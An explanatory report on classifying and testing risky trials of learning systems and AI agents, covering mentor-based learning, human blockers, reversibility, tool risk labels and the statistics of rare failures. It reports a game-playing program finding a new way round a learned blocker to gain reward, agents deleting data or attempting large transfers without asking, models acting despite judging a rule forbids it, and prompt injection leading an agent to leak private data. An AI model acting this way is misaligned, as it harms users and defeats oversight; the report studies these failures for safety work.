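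Their first theorem shows that, in general, a learner that asks its mentor for advice in a shrinking fraction of rounds can end up almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is very slightly dangerous, and the learner can't use advice about one section to choose in another.

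Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 requests for help. If the slope that limits how fast danger can rise is 1, a wrong action never carries a risk of catastrophe above one in 20,000. But the learner can get help in at most a tenth of the sections and must guess in the rest. It will guess wrong about 450,000 times, which reduces its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round to well below one in 10,000.

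The positive theorem assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a set simple enough to learn from examples when mistakes are harmless. This means the set has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the situations aren't too concentrated. The algorithm mostly follows an ordinary learning method, but it asks for help when it hasn't seen the mentor choose its planned action in a similar enough situation. The learning method keeps the number of mistakes low, and asking for help keeps each mistake from being very dangerous. Regret and the rate of asking for help both approach zero.

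The result relies on an assumption called local generalization. Write m(x) for the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) for the chance that action a avoids catastrophe there. The assumption is that, for any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

for some fixed number L. In words, reusing the mentor's advice from a similar situation adds only a little risk, and the added risk is at most proportional to how different the situations are.

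This requires a measure of similarity that places situations far apart when their risks differ greatly. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues give the example of a spot on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a sensible measure would have to place the two far apart. For the delivery robot, a crouching child and a rubbish bag may look much alike to a camera at dusk, yet driving close to the child is far more dangerous. The algorithm doesn't need the value of L or an explanation of why two situations differ, but it must detect without error when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem.

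The same 2025 paper extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments with traps. It compares the learner with a mentor who starts from the same state and then acts independently. If the learner pulls the fatal lever and the mentor doesn't, the reward the learner misses in every later round counts towards its regret. The average regret per round still approaches zero, and so does the rate at which the learner asks for help.

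However, the rates are slow. Both bounds grow as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. For T = 1 million rounds, ignoring constants, this is about 32,000 when n = 1 and about 530,000 when n = 10. In the latter case, the guarantee would allow the learner to ask for help in more than half of the rounds. The authors say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

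Mentors aren't always available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing, which guarantees a reward of zero. Acting earns at most 1 per round but can lose any amount. The learner starts with a policy that works in familiar situations and assumes that rewards change only gradually as situations become less familiar.

Caution is provably necessary, since a learner that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very strange situations are common enough. It can also be proved that if every situation is far from familiar, even a cautious learner can't be sure of doing well, because doing nothing doesn't show what acting would have done.

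The algorithm therefore acts only within a trusted region around familiar cases, and stops acting in any part of that region where the evidence already shows harm. The region's radius grows with the logarithm of the planned number of rounds, so going from 1,000 rounds to a million only doubles it. The algorithm always abstains outside the region, giving up whatever it might have gained there. It can still make bad mistakes within the region, but it is designed to avoid catastrophic ones.

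An acknowledged weakness of the model is that any loss, however large, stops being catastrophic if the run is long enough to make up for it. This is reasonable for financial losses but not for deaths.

### A person who blocks the mistakes

Before most of these theorems, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried a more direct approach in *Trial without Error* (2017). A person watched every frame of three slowed-down Atari games as a program learned to play them, and blocked any action that would cause a catastrophe. The program got a penalty, and the game received a safe action instead. The researchers then trained a classifier, the "Blocker", on the person's decisions, and it took over the blocking for the rest of the training.

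Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so "Trial without Error" defines some. In Pong, the program wasn't allowed to move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it wasn't allowed to shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner it wasn't allowed to die on the first level. The paper includes only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. In many real accidents, the decisive error comes much earlier.

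Without supervision, the programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With about four and a half hours of human supervision followed by the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but that is still about one death every 10,000 frames.

In Road Runner, a program can score more by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats the easy first level. The first version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. But the program kept trying actions and repeating those that raised its score, and after 16 million frames it found another way, which was to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker apparently didn't recognise the danger because that position looked unlike its training examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes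 in the labels and retrained it, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

Saunders and colleagues also tried penalties without blocking, and the programs never stopped causing catastrophes. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) explains why this happens. A neural network keeps learning from new experience, and once a program avoids a catastrophe, examples of it become rare or disappear from the training data. The network then forgets what it had learned about avoiding the catastrophe. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues found that even after a program had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The program stopped attempting catastrophic actions completely only when they switched off both learning and random choice.

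Human time was the other obstacle. The time needed is the product of the time per observation, the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and the number of examples the Blocker needs. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Supervision takes longer when the program is better at avoiding catastrophes. A program that already avoids them attempts one only about every 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples from it would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, the estimate was at least a year.

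Later work has done more to help programs avoid repeating catastrophes than to prevent the first one. Lipton and colleagues store dangerous states separately, so that they never drop out of training, and use a second network to signal when the program is approaching one. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, record each catastrophic action in a database that a group of learners can share, so none repeats it. They assume that the environment has distinct, repeatable states and that the learner finds out which action caused the harm. Even then, some learner has to make each mistake once, which would be acceptable if the mistake cracked a sensor housing but not if it injured a child.

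### What waiting is worth

When nobody knows which lever is fatal, it may be possible to run a test first. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed why a test can be worth the resources it uses before an irreversible decision. Their argument underlies the "option" that Sunstein recommends to regulators.

Suppose a laboratory can launch a system that it will not be able to recall. With probability 0.6 the launch gains 40 units, and with probability 0.4 it loses 50. Launching now is worth

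0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 50 = 4.

This is positive, so a team that considers only launching now or never will launch. But suppose a test costing 5 would show for certain which case is true. The team would run the test and launch only if the news was good, which is worth

0.6 × 40 − 5 = 19.

Waiting adds 15 after paying for the test, because it removes the possible loss of 50. The team should be willing to pay up to 20 for the test.

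The test is worth buying here because a bad launch cannot be undone. If the team could recall a bad launch after losing only 5, launching now would be worth 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 5 = 22, which is better than testing first. Trial and error would then be the sensible method.

Real tests rarely settle the question. If this test is wrong 10% of the time, whether the system is good or bad, the team will sometimes abandon a good system or launch a bad one, and the value of testing first falls from 19 to 14.6. Once the error rate passes about 34%, testing first is worth less than launching immediately.

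Guarantees for learners that ask for help are only relative to the mentor's performance, and mentors make errors too. If a mentor has a 1% chance of causing a death in each round, a learner that matches the mentor perfectly has zero regret but only a 37% chance of getting through 100 rounds without causing a death. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

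Avoiding trial and error by doing nothing also carries risk. Liaw and Plaut give doing nothing a reward of zero, which suits a robot still in the laboratory. But a delivery robot that stops halfway across a road could cause harm, as could a surgical robot that stops mid-operation. A team needs to check that the default of doing nothing is safe wherever the system might use it.

Waiting can also lead to deaths that the system would have prevented. In the example, delay is worthwhile as long as it causes a loss of less than 15 units on top of the price of the test. If postponing a surgical robot for a year causes a greater loss than that because patients die without it, then by this calculation the team should launch now. This result is uncomfortable because the patients who die waiting and those whom a faulty robot would kill are different people, and counting their deaths in a single total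 treats them as interchangeable.

The calculation also assumes that the test itself is harmless. A simulation or a trial with dummies may be, but if the only decisive test of a robot is to release it among children, the test exposes them to the same danger it is meant to assess.

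## How can researchers classify a trial before running it?

Researchers who can't afford to find out by trial and error have to classify a trial from what they already know. They can do this by answering six questions in order and writing the answers down, so that someone outside the team can check them:

1. What can the system do?
2. What can it reach, including motors, networks, credentials (passwords and keys) and people?
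3. What is the worst credible outcome?
4. Could anyone repair it, and if so, who?
5. Would anyone notice the harm before it was complete?
6. Which safeguards do these answers rely on?

The worst outcome comes third because people who begin with it tend to imagine only accidents that fit the intended task.

### Six answers for one agent

Suppose a hospital wants to try an AI agent that deletes duplicate scans from its research archive and emails the researchers who own them.

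To answer the first question, the team needs more than the hospital's hope that the agent will delete duplicates. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper on robots for hazardous places, recommends defining each task beforehand, including its steps and the ways it might fail. The team should also list the agent's basic commands, which here are read, delete and send. The agent may combine these in ways nobody has thought of, but the list itself is short.

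The agent's account determines what it can reach. To save time, the IT department has lent it an existing account that can also open the live records doctors use and send email to anyone. The agent can therefore affect patients who are not involved in the research.

The first two answers lead to the third through a plausible series of events. The agent might mistake a follow-up scan for a duplicate and delete it from the live records. If that was the only scan showing that a tumour had grown, the doctors may leave the treatment unchanged and the patient may die.

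A team can also misjudge which step causes the harm. *MobileGrail* (2026) compares two buttons in the Dropbox app. Tapping "Delete link" opens a confirmation dialog, but tapping "Share" after choosing a recipient shares the file immediately. A supervisor who expects another screen after "Share" would intervene only after the file had been shared.

On the fourth question, *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring exactly what was there before an agent acted. There must be a complete record of the earlier state. The people responsible for the agent must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. If an agent deletes a scan, the hospital's nightly backup may meet the first condition, but the deletion fails the second because only the IT department can restore the scan. Emailing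 patient records to an outsider fails the third condition once the email arrives.

Rewinding an agent doesn't undo what it has changed in the world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's memory, which its operators can always cut back to an earlier point, from its changes to the world, which they can reverse only in part. Trying to reverse those changes can also do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a whole file, they erased a colleague's later edits in every test that included such edits.

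The fifth question is whether someone would notice the damage in time to undo it. The agent can delete a scan in milliseconds, but a doctor might not look for it for months, and by then the hospital may have overwritten the backup. Software errors don't always produce a warning. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested edits that refer to a place in a file by its line number. When the files had shifted by a single line, these edits silently corrupted 99.1% of them.

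The answers so far rely on a backup and on someone who can restore it. The team should name every such safeguard and check that the accident it guards against wouldn't disable it. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an aircraft with a system for clearing smoke after a battery malfunction. When a battery malfunctioned in 2013, the unit that powered the smoke-clearing system also shut down.

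### Rating the trial with and without safeguards

The team should answer the questions once as if the safeguards didn't exist and once with them in place. Nuclear engineers already work this way. The US definition of a nuclear hazard, which the Department of Energy (2005) repeats in a draft handbook, does not take into account how likely or credible an accident is or whether anything would reduce its consequences. The department puts a facility in one of three categories according to whether an unmitigated release could do significant harm off the site, elsewhere on the site, or only nearby. The Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-3009-2014 Roll-out* (2015), a set of training slides, covers evaluation without safeguards, evaluation with them, and the selection of controls. The rating without safeguards also determines how much analysis a site needs. EFCOG, a group of the department's contractors,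 expects more rigorous documentation as the potential unmitigated consequences increase.

Without safeguards, the hospital's trial is high-consequence. The team could instead give the agent a copy of the archive with the patients' names removed, an account that can access nothing else, and no email access. The worst credible outcome would then be a ruined copy, so the trial would be ordinary.

If the team records only "ordinary", a colleague who turns email back on six weeks later won't know what that restriction was preventing. The first rating shows how much depends on the safeguards and therefore how carefully to test them. Recording only "high-consequence" would give the trial on the copy the same label as the trial on live records, so the form wouldn't show that using the copy is safer.

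Some safeguards lower a trial's residual risk (the risk that remains after counting safeguards) without changing its class. A nurse who glances at each deletion before it happens would make a death less likely, but she might still approve the wrong deletion, so the trial is still high-consequence.

### Two ways to look for accidents

The third of the six questions is usually the hardest, because someone has to think of the accident. Engineers have systematic methods for this, and two of them give different results for the robot arm whose gripper could crush a technician's hand.

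Suppose the technician places an object between the gripper's fingers and takes her hand away. A camera films the object, and the program closes the gripper once the object has been still for one second.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers write down how each part of a system could fail and what would follow.

| Part | How it could fail | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The picture freezes | The program sees an object that isn't moving and closes the gripper, perhaps on a hand |
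| Gripper motor | It jams while closed | A trapped hand stays trapped |
| Stop button | A wire comes loose | Pressing the button does nothing |

Many versions of the method also score each failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect, and multiply the scores. A rare but fatal failure can therefore score lower than a common nuisance, which is also a drawback of the combined ratings in the car and military standards.

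System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for hazards in commands instead of parts. The engineers first state what they want to prevent, here the gripper closing on a hand. They then draw who or what controls the gripper and what information each controller gets. The program sends "open" and "close" and gets pictures from the camera, while the technician can press the stop button. Next, the engineers look for unsafe commands. Thomas (2013) lists four ways a command can be hazardous, and each applies to the gripper.

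| What is wrong with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The gripper has caught a hand, and the program never sends "open" |
| It is unsafe at that moment | The program sends "close" while a hand is between the fingers |
| It comes too early or too late | The program sends "open" several seconds after catching a hand |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The gripper stops opening before the gap is wide enough to free the hand |

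Finally, the engineers ask how each of these could happen. The program might send "close" at the wrong moment because the technician is holding the object still while she lines it up. The camera and motor work and the program follows its instructions, but the designers assumed that a still object meant no hand was there. A team that had only the first table might buy a more reliable camera, which would not prevent this accident, instead of a sensor that detects hands, which would.

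An accident of this kind killed two people in Warsaw in 1993, when an Airbus landed in a crosswind on a wet runway. Its software was designed to allow braking only on the ground, which it detected from the weight on the wheels and how fast they turned. One side touched down first and the wheels skidded on the water, so the software delayed the wheel brakes by four seconds and the reverse thrust by nine. Thomas (2018) points out that the software did exactly what its designers had intended.

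Leveson and Thomas describe another case, which happened during a trial. A Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front, as planned, and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software launched a live missile instead. Apparently nobody had known that the software would switch missiles if the selected one was badly placed.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. Leveson developed the method, and some of these comparisons come from workshops devoted to it, so more evidence from people with no stake in the result would be useful. But the basic objection to FMEA seems right. An analysis that lists the ways parts can break tends to miss accidents in which nothing breaks, and these accidents are a large part of the concern about autonomous systems.

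### Don't do things you can't undo

Both methods need engineers who know the system. A robot in a situation nobody analysed has to judge for itself, and the roboticist Maarja Kruusmaa and her colleagues proposed a simple rule for this: don't do things you can't undo. In *Intrinsic Robot Safety through Reversibility of Actions*, a thesis Kruusmaa supervised, Gavšin (2011) turned the rule into two procedures.

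One procedure works without a map or model. The robot performs an action, then the opposite action, and measures how far it is from its original state. If it drives forward a metre and back a metre on an open floor, it returns to where it started. If a wall stops it halfway, it ends up behind its starting point. The robot then avoids actions that it failed to reverse in similar situations. In simulation, this was enough to make robots avoid obstacles without being programmed to.

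In the other procedure, the robot uses a model of its surroundings to estimate how much effort it would take to undo an action. A robot vacuum cleaner that wants to clean under a chair calculates whether it could push the chair away, drive round it and push it back. If the effort is below a threshold, it may go ahead. In simulated and real tests with a movable obstacle, a robot using this rule covered more of the floor.

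Gavšin doesn't think the rule can control a robot by itself. A cleaning robot's job is irreversible, and a robot that avoided every irreversible action would usually do nothing. He therefore uses the rule only when none of the designers' own rules apply. The rule also has the same gap as the requirement that a helicopter get home, because the robot's original state may not include the people around it.

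Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, point out that Kruusmaa's approach needs examples of actions paired with their reversals, which are hard to collect in large environments. They instead train a neural network to predict which of two observations from a program's past experience came first. If vases are always whole before they are broken, the network learns to predict the order with near certainty, which suggests that the program cannot undo the change. If a door is open before it is closed about as often as the reverse, the network's predictions are no better than chance, which suggests that the program can undo the change.

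The network's predictions give each action a score, which is roughly the probability that the old state turns up after the new one. A theorem shows that the true score is at least half the chance that the program, behaving as it usually does, will return to the old state. So if the true score is 0.05, that chance is at most 10%. The theorem sets no minimum on the chance when the score is high, which is unfortunate for safety because the dangerous mistake is to treat a permanent action as reversible.

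The method worked well in simulated tasks. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes round a warehouse, one bad push can make a level impossible to finish, while another that looks just as bad can be undone in 17 moves. A program penalized for irreversible moves learned to solve all 1,000 test levels. In another task, walking on grass permanently spoiled it. A filter that rejected low-scoring actions let a program learn to reach its goal without spoiling any grass, although it learned more slowly.

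However, the filter for the grass task had learned from a program that wandered at random, so some learner had presumably made the mistakes first, as with the shared database of catastrophic actions. If the threshold is too low, the filter misses some irreversible actions, and if it is too high, the program can't learn its task. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses this kind of estimate more modestly, to decide when a learning robot should ask a person to reset it.

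### Labels on tools

Software agents usually act through tools that other people wrote, such as a program that sends email or deletes a file. Those people know what their tools do, so they could label them. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, has had such labels since March 2025. A post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog describes the four that concern risk, which indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes can be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. If a label is missing, the standard assumes the riskier answer.

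An agent's software can use these labels to skip confirmation for a tool that only reads and show a warning before one that deletes. But the labels are defined as hints in the standard, because a dishonest author can label a tool that deletes files "read-only". The maintainers advise people who need a guarantee to use network controls or a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running programs) instead.

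Even an honest label leaves out most of what a team needs to answer the fourth screening question, since "destructive" doesn't specify who could repair the damage. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes that specify who could repair it.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing outside | Act |
| R1 | The agent's side can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then report |
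| R2 | A further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can recall or make up for the effect | Never act without authorisation |

They gave draft classes to 536 tools and compared 481 of them with the classes implied by the standard's hints. The classes differed for 118 tools, or about a quarter. For 20 tools, an agent that followed the hints would have gone ahead where the draft class required it to ask.

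When Sufi reviewed a sample with the help of an AI model, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were higher. The comparison doesn't show which set of ratings was right. Rating is difficult partly because one tool can belong in several classes. Closing a browser tab with half-written text, for example, could be undone in some tests but not in others, depending on the browser and the kind of text box. A team should therefore classify what the tool will do in its own trial and treat the published label as a starting point.

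### How well agents recognise a point of no return

Recent tests cast doubt on whether a team can rely on agents to recognize irreversible actions and stop to ask before taking them. In *Hijacking JARVIS* (2025), researchers asked an agent to delete one recipe from a phone app and showed it a false message that the app was corrupted. The agent cleared the app's data without checking the message or asking the user.

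*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each pair, the agent should act. In the other, a single changed detail means it should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts, or never does, gets no pair right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models handled 81% of the "act" versions correctly but only 59% of the "stop" versions.

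The agents were no more careful in tasks where a mistake would alter files, bookings or accounts. They refused in 63% of those tasks and in 62% of tasks that only asked for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) explains that such early steps limit which corrections are still possible. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

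Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better, but general progress doesn't guarantee this. Of the four model families that Liu and colleagues followed over time, two became better at stopping and two became worse at it as they became better at acting.

Recognising danger may not be enough to stop a model from acting. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which three mid-sized open models judged that a rule forbade an action and still preferred to take it. When the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to push the judgement towards "block", the judgement changed strongly, but the preference for the action moved at most 3.6% as far as it did under an equally large adjustment aimed at the action itself.

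For now, a team shouldn't count an agent's own caution as a safeguard in the sixth question. A simple check outside the model is easier to rely on. Althoubi built one that examines shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) before they run. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of valid ones. It only detects malformed commands, so it would miss a well-formed command to delete the wrong folder.

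### One run or five hundred

A team may classify a single run correctly and still make a poor decision about the whole research programme. Suppose each run of a robot in an empty warehouse has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a fire that does £10 million of damage, and a £20,000 fire-suppression system would remove 90% of that risk.

The expected loss per run is £10 million ÷ 10,000 = £1,000. The system saves 90% of this, or £900, so for one run it looks like a waste of £19,100. Over 500 runs it saves £450,000 and still costs £20,000. It pays for itself by the 23rd run. (If the first fire would end the programme, the saving over 500 runs is slightly smaller, about £438,000.)

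A manager who approves runs one at a time, considering only the next run, would decide against the system all 500 times, and each decision would be right by that calculation. The programme would then have a 4.9% chance of at least one fire, compared with 0.5% if the manager had bought the system. People are also more likely to take the risk seriously when it is stated as about 1 in 20 for the programme rather than 1 in 10,000 for each run.

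The team should answer the six questions for the whole programme as well as for each kind of run, and include runs by other groups that use the same system. The worst outcome of the programme may differ from that of a single run. If each of 500 runs publishes one harmless detail about a patient, the details together may identify her.

This example is easy because the losses are financial, and losing £10 million in one fire is roughly as bad as losing the same amount in many small ones. The calculation works less well for deaths. A team could put a price on a life and do the same calculation, but a favourable result wouldn't make a high-consequence trial ordinary.

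### When nobody knows the probability

The 1 in 10,000 figure was invented, and real teams seldom have such a figure for a new system. They can instead calculate how likely the fire would have to be for the safeguard to be worth its cost. For 500 runs, this break-even chance is £20,000 ÷ (0.9 × £10 million × 500), or about 1 in 225,000 per run. The team then only has to decide whether it is confident that the real chance is lower. For a single run, the break-even chance is 1 in 450, and engineers might reasonably claim that the real chance is lower than that.

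Researchers can classify a trial without estimating a probability, because the class requires only a credible path to serious harm. The US nuclear definition ignores even credibility. This suits a facility that holds large amounts of plutonium, but a robotics laboratory that did the same would have to prepare for every imaginable accident. A reasonable compromise is to ask, as before, for a step-by-step account of how the harm could happen without a freak coincidence. When the system is new, the lack of past accidents doesn't refute such an account.

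If a team classes a dangerous trial as ordinary, someone may die, whereas classing a harmless trial as high-consequence wastes time and money. Caution therefore makes sense when in doubt, but only up to a point, because people stop paying attention to warnings that are nearly always false. The Model Context Protocol post notes that developers of autonomous agents already treat confirmation requests as friction. Waghmare and Sufi applied a simple rule, asking before every change, to 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, and it produced 1,895 requests for approval. Someone who has approved that many requests may well approve a dangerous one out of habit.

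Over-classification can also be dangerous. If a harmless test on dummies requires as long a form as a test on a pavement, a team in a hurry has less reason to run the dummy test first.

### When the answers change during a trial

The six answers describe the system at the time the team wrote them. Suppose the hospital's agent is working on real scans, with permission to email the researchers, and halfway through the trial someone gives it a web search tool to look up file formats. The agent can now read private data, read text written by strangers and send messages out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", because a web page can contain hidden instructions that lead the agent to send the private data to an attacker. The danger comes from the three abilities together, so the team would miss it if they classified the search tool by itself.

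Software can do some of this reclassification. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that moves any tool that can send information out to R4 once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to records of earlier runs in which an attacker had succeeded. In the 29 runs where they could identify the harmful action, the rule would have required approval for that action every time, compared with 18 times for a simpler rule that requires approval before every change. Across the 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have produced only nine more requests than the simpler rule. All 11 extra catches came from treating a visit to a web page as a way to leak data, so the result depends heavily on that choice. The records also come from a single older model, and nobody was there to answer the requests.

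Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, said that OpenAI had relied on an assessment made at the start of one of the AI tests that affected outside systems in 2026, although a long task can create new risks as the model acquires new capabilities (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). He wants a new assessment after each such change, to check the model's abilities and its access to tools again and decide whether to let the task go on.

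A team can decide beforehand which changes will pause a trial. These should include the loss of any safeguard the second rating depends on, a person entering an area the form describes as empty, and a new tool, password or software version. The trial should also pause if the system does something the first answer didn't list, because that answer was wrong and the later ones may be too.

Sometimes the new answers will justify a lower class, for example because the team has removed the agent's access to email. Waghmare and Sufi require a written reason for lowering a class, and they don't allow lowering for an action that discloses information to outsiders. Raising a class should be much easier, and anyone on the team should be able to pause a run and ask for the six questions to be answered again.

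## How much can testing show about rare deaths?

A team would often need an enormous number of runs to estimate, by counting deaths, how likely its system is to kill someone. Counting works for cracked sensor housings, which are common and cheap to replace.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, and each trial has the same unknown chance p of failing. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, the record would be a remarkable piece of luck, so the team can reject large values. Statisticians usually put the limit where the chance of the record is 5%:

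(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on a failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials without a failure, so it is about 1% after 300 such trials and about 0.1% after 3,000. Even if the 4,000 trouble-free crossings before the Tallinn bus accident were independent, they could exclude only accident rates above about 1 in 1,300 crossings.

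The bound means that a system with p above 3/n would have produced a clean record less than one time in 20. It is easy to misread as a 95% probability that p is below 3/n. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that these two kinds of confidence have "radically different meanings", although people base decisions on both.

Under the rule, a team would need 300,000 trials without a death to show that the risk of death per trial is below 1 in 100,000, the level that keeps the total risk for 1,000 trials under 1%. That is 300 times as many trials as in the programme itself. If the system turned out to be more dangerous than the team hoped, people would die during the tests.

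### 275 million miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a trial, a fleet must drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show that its rate is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before they went on sale.

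Driving 275 million miles is now feasible. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million such miles in five urban areas. It drives millions more every week, so it must have passed 275 million soon afterwards. But most of those miles came from a commercial service, roughly as Kalra and Paddock expected, so the public was already exposed while the evidence accumulated.

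The 275 million miles must also be free of deaths. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. If the cars are only 20% better than people, showing that they are better, rather than just no worse, takes billions of miles.

### Rates too low to test

Aviation engineers had met the same problem, with a much stricter target. Airliner designers aim for no more than one catastrophic failure of a critical system in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years running one copy or 340 years running a thousand at once.

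In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that no known shortcut avoids this testing. One candidate was to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and checking that the failures are independent, at the level the calculation needs, takes about as much testing as checking the whole system directly.

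Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by a different route. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion and treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is

t / (t + s).

If s equals t, this is one half. A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of running another year without failing, and the assessor would need to see 99 years without a failure to be 99% sure of one more. Littlewood and Strigini thought that a careful development process and experience with earlier programs could add some confidence, but nowhere near enough to support a claim of one in a billion.

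The death rate of human drivers is an easier standard to test against than the rate aircraft designers aim for. At 25 miles per hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is one death in about 3.7 million hours, which is about 270 times the aircraft target. A large taxi fleet can therefore get close to showing whether it meets the human standard within a few years.

### Starting with a belief

Unlike Littlewood and Strigini's assessor, who had no opinion, real engineers usually know something about their system, and Bayesian inference lets them combine that knowledge with test results. The ordinary form of Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, but hardly anyone has good grounds for one.

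Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the part of the prior that an assessor can defend, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. It then uses whichever complete prior gives the worst answer among those that fit this statement. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) uses this method to find the lowest possible chance that a program will handle its next m tasks after a record with no failures.

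To see how this works, suppose engineers are 90% confident that their robot has no fatal fault, and have no idea how bad a fault would be if there was one. Write θ for the 90% and x for the chance that a faulty robot would have got through the trials so far. The chance that the robot gets through the same number again is

(θ + (1 − θ)x²) / (θ + (1 − θ)x).

The engineers don't know x, so they take the value that makes the result smallest. A severe fault would probably have shown up already, and a very rare one will probably stay hidden for the next stretch too. The result is smallest between these extremes, at x ≈ 0.49, where it is 97.4%. The same calculation works for stretches of other lengths and for other starting beliefs.

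| Initial confidence that there is no fatal fault | Chance of surviving a tenth as many trials again | As many again | Ten times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | at least 97.4% | at least 82.8% | at least 59.6% |
| 90% | at least 99.6% | at least 97.4% | at least 92.7% |
| 99% | at least 99.96% | at least 99.7% | at least 99.3% |

Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini turned this into a method for releasing self-driving cars gradually, which they call bootstrapping. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that they base each stage of deployment on a lower bound on the chance of getting through a limited future period safely. Each safe period justifies a somewhat longer one. If each stage adds 10% to the total distance, 25 stages increase it more than tenfold.

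The table shows how much the result depends on the initial belief. If the engineers start with no confidence that the robot lacks a fatal fault, the worst-case chance of avoiding a death is zero however many trials it has completed. The first stage is also unprotected, because the engineers can claim only 90% before any trials. Over an unlimited future the bound stays at 90%, since a fault could always be rare enough to have remained hidden. Trials without a death therefore give confidence only about the near future.

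The 90% has to come from other evidence, such as the record of earlier products built in the same way. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) uses the same kind of starting belief for robots. Nobody could seriously believe that a car in traffic has zero chance of a fatal crash, so the engineers would have to substitute a rate too low to matter over the period in question. Even that looks hard to justify for a new kind of system with few predecessors. The method's main merit may be that it makes engineers state their starting belief, so that a sceptic who would have said 50% can see how that would change the result.

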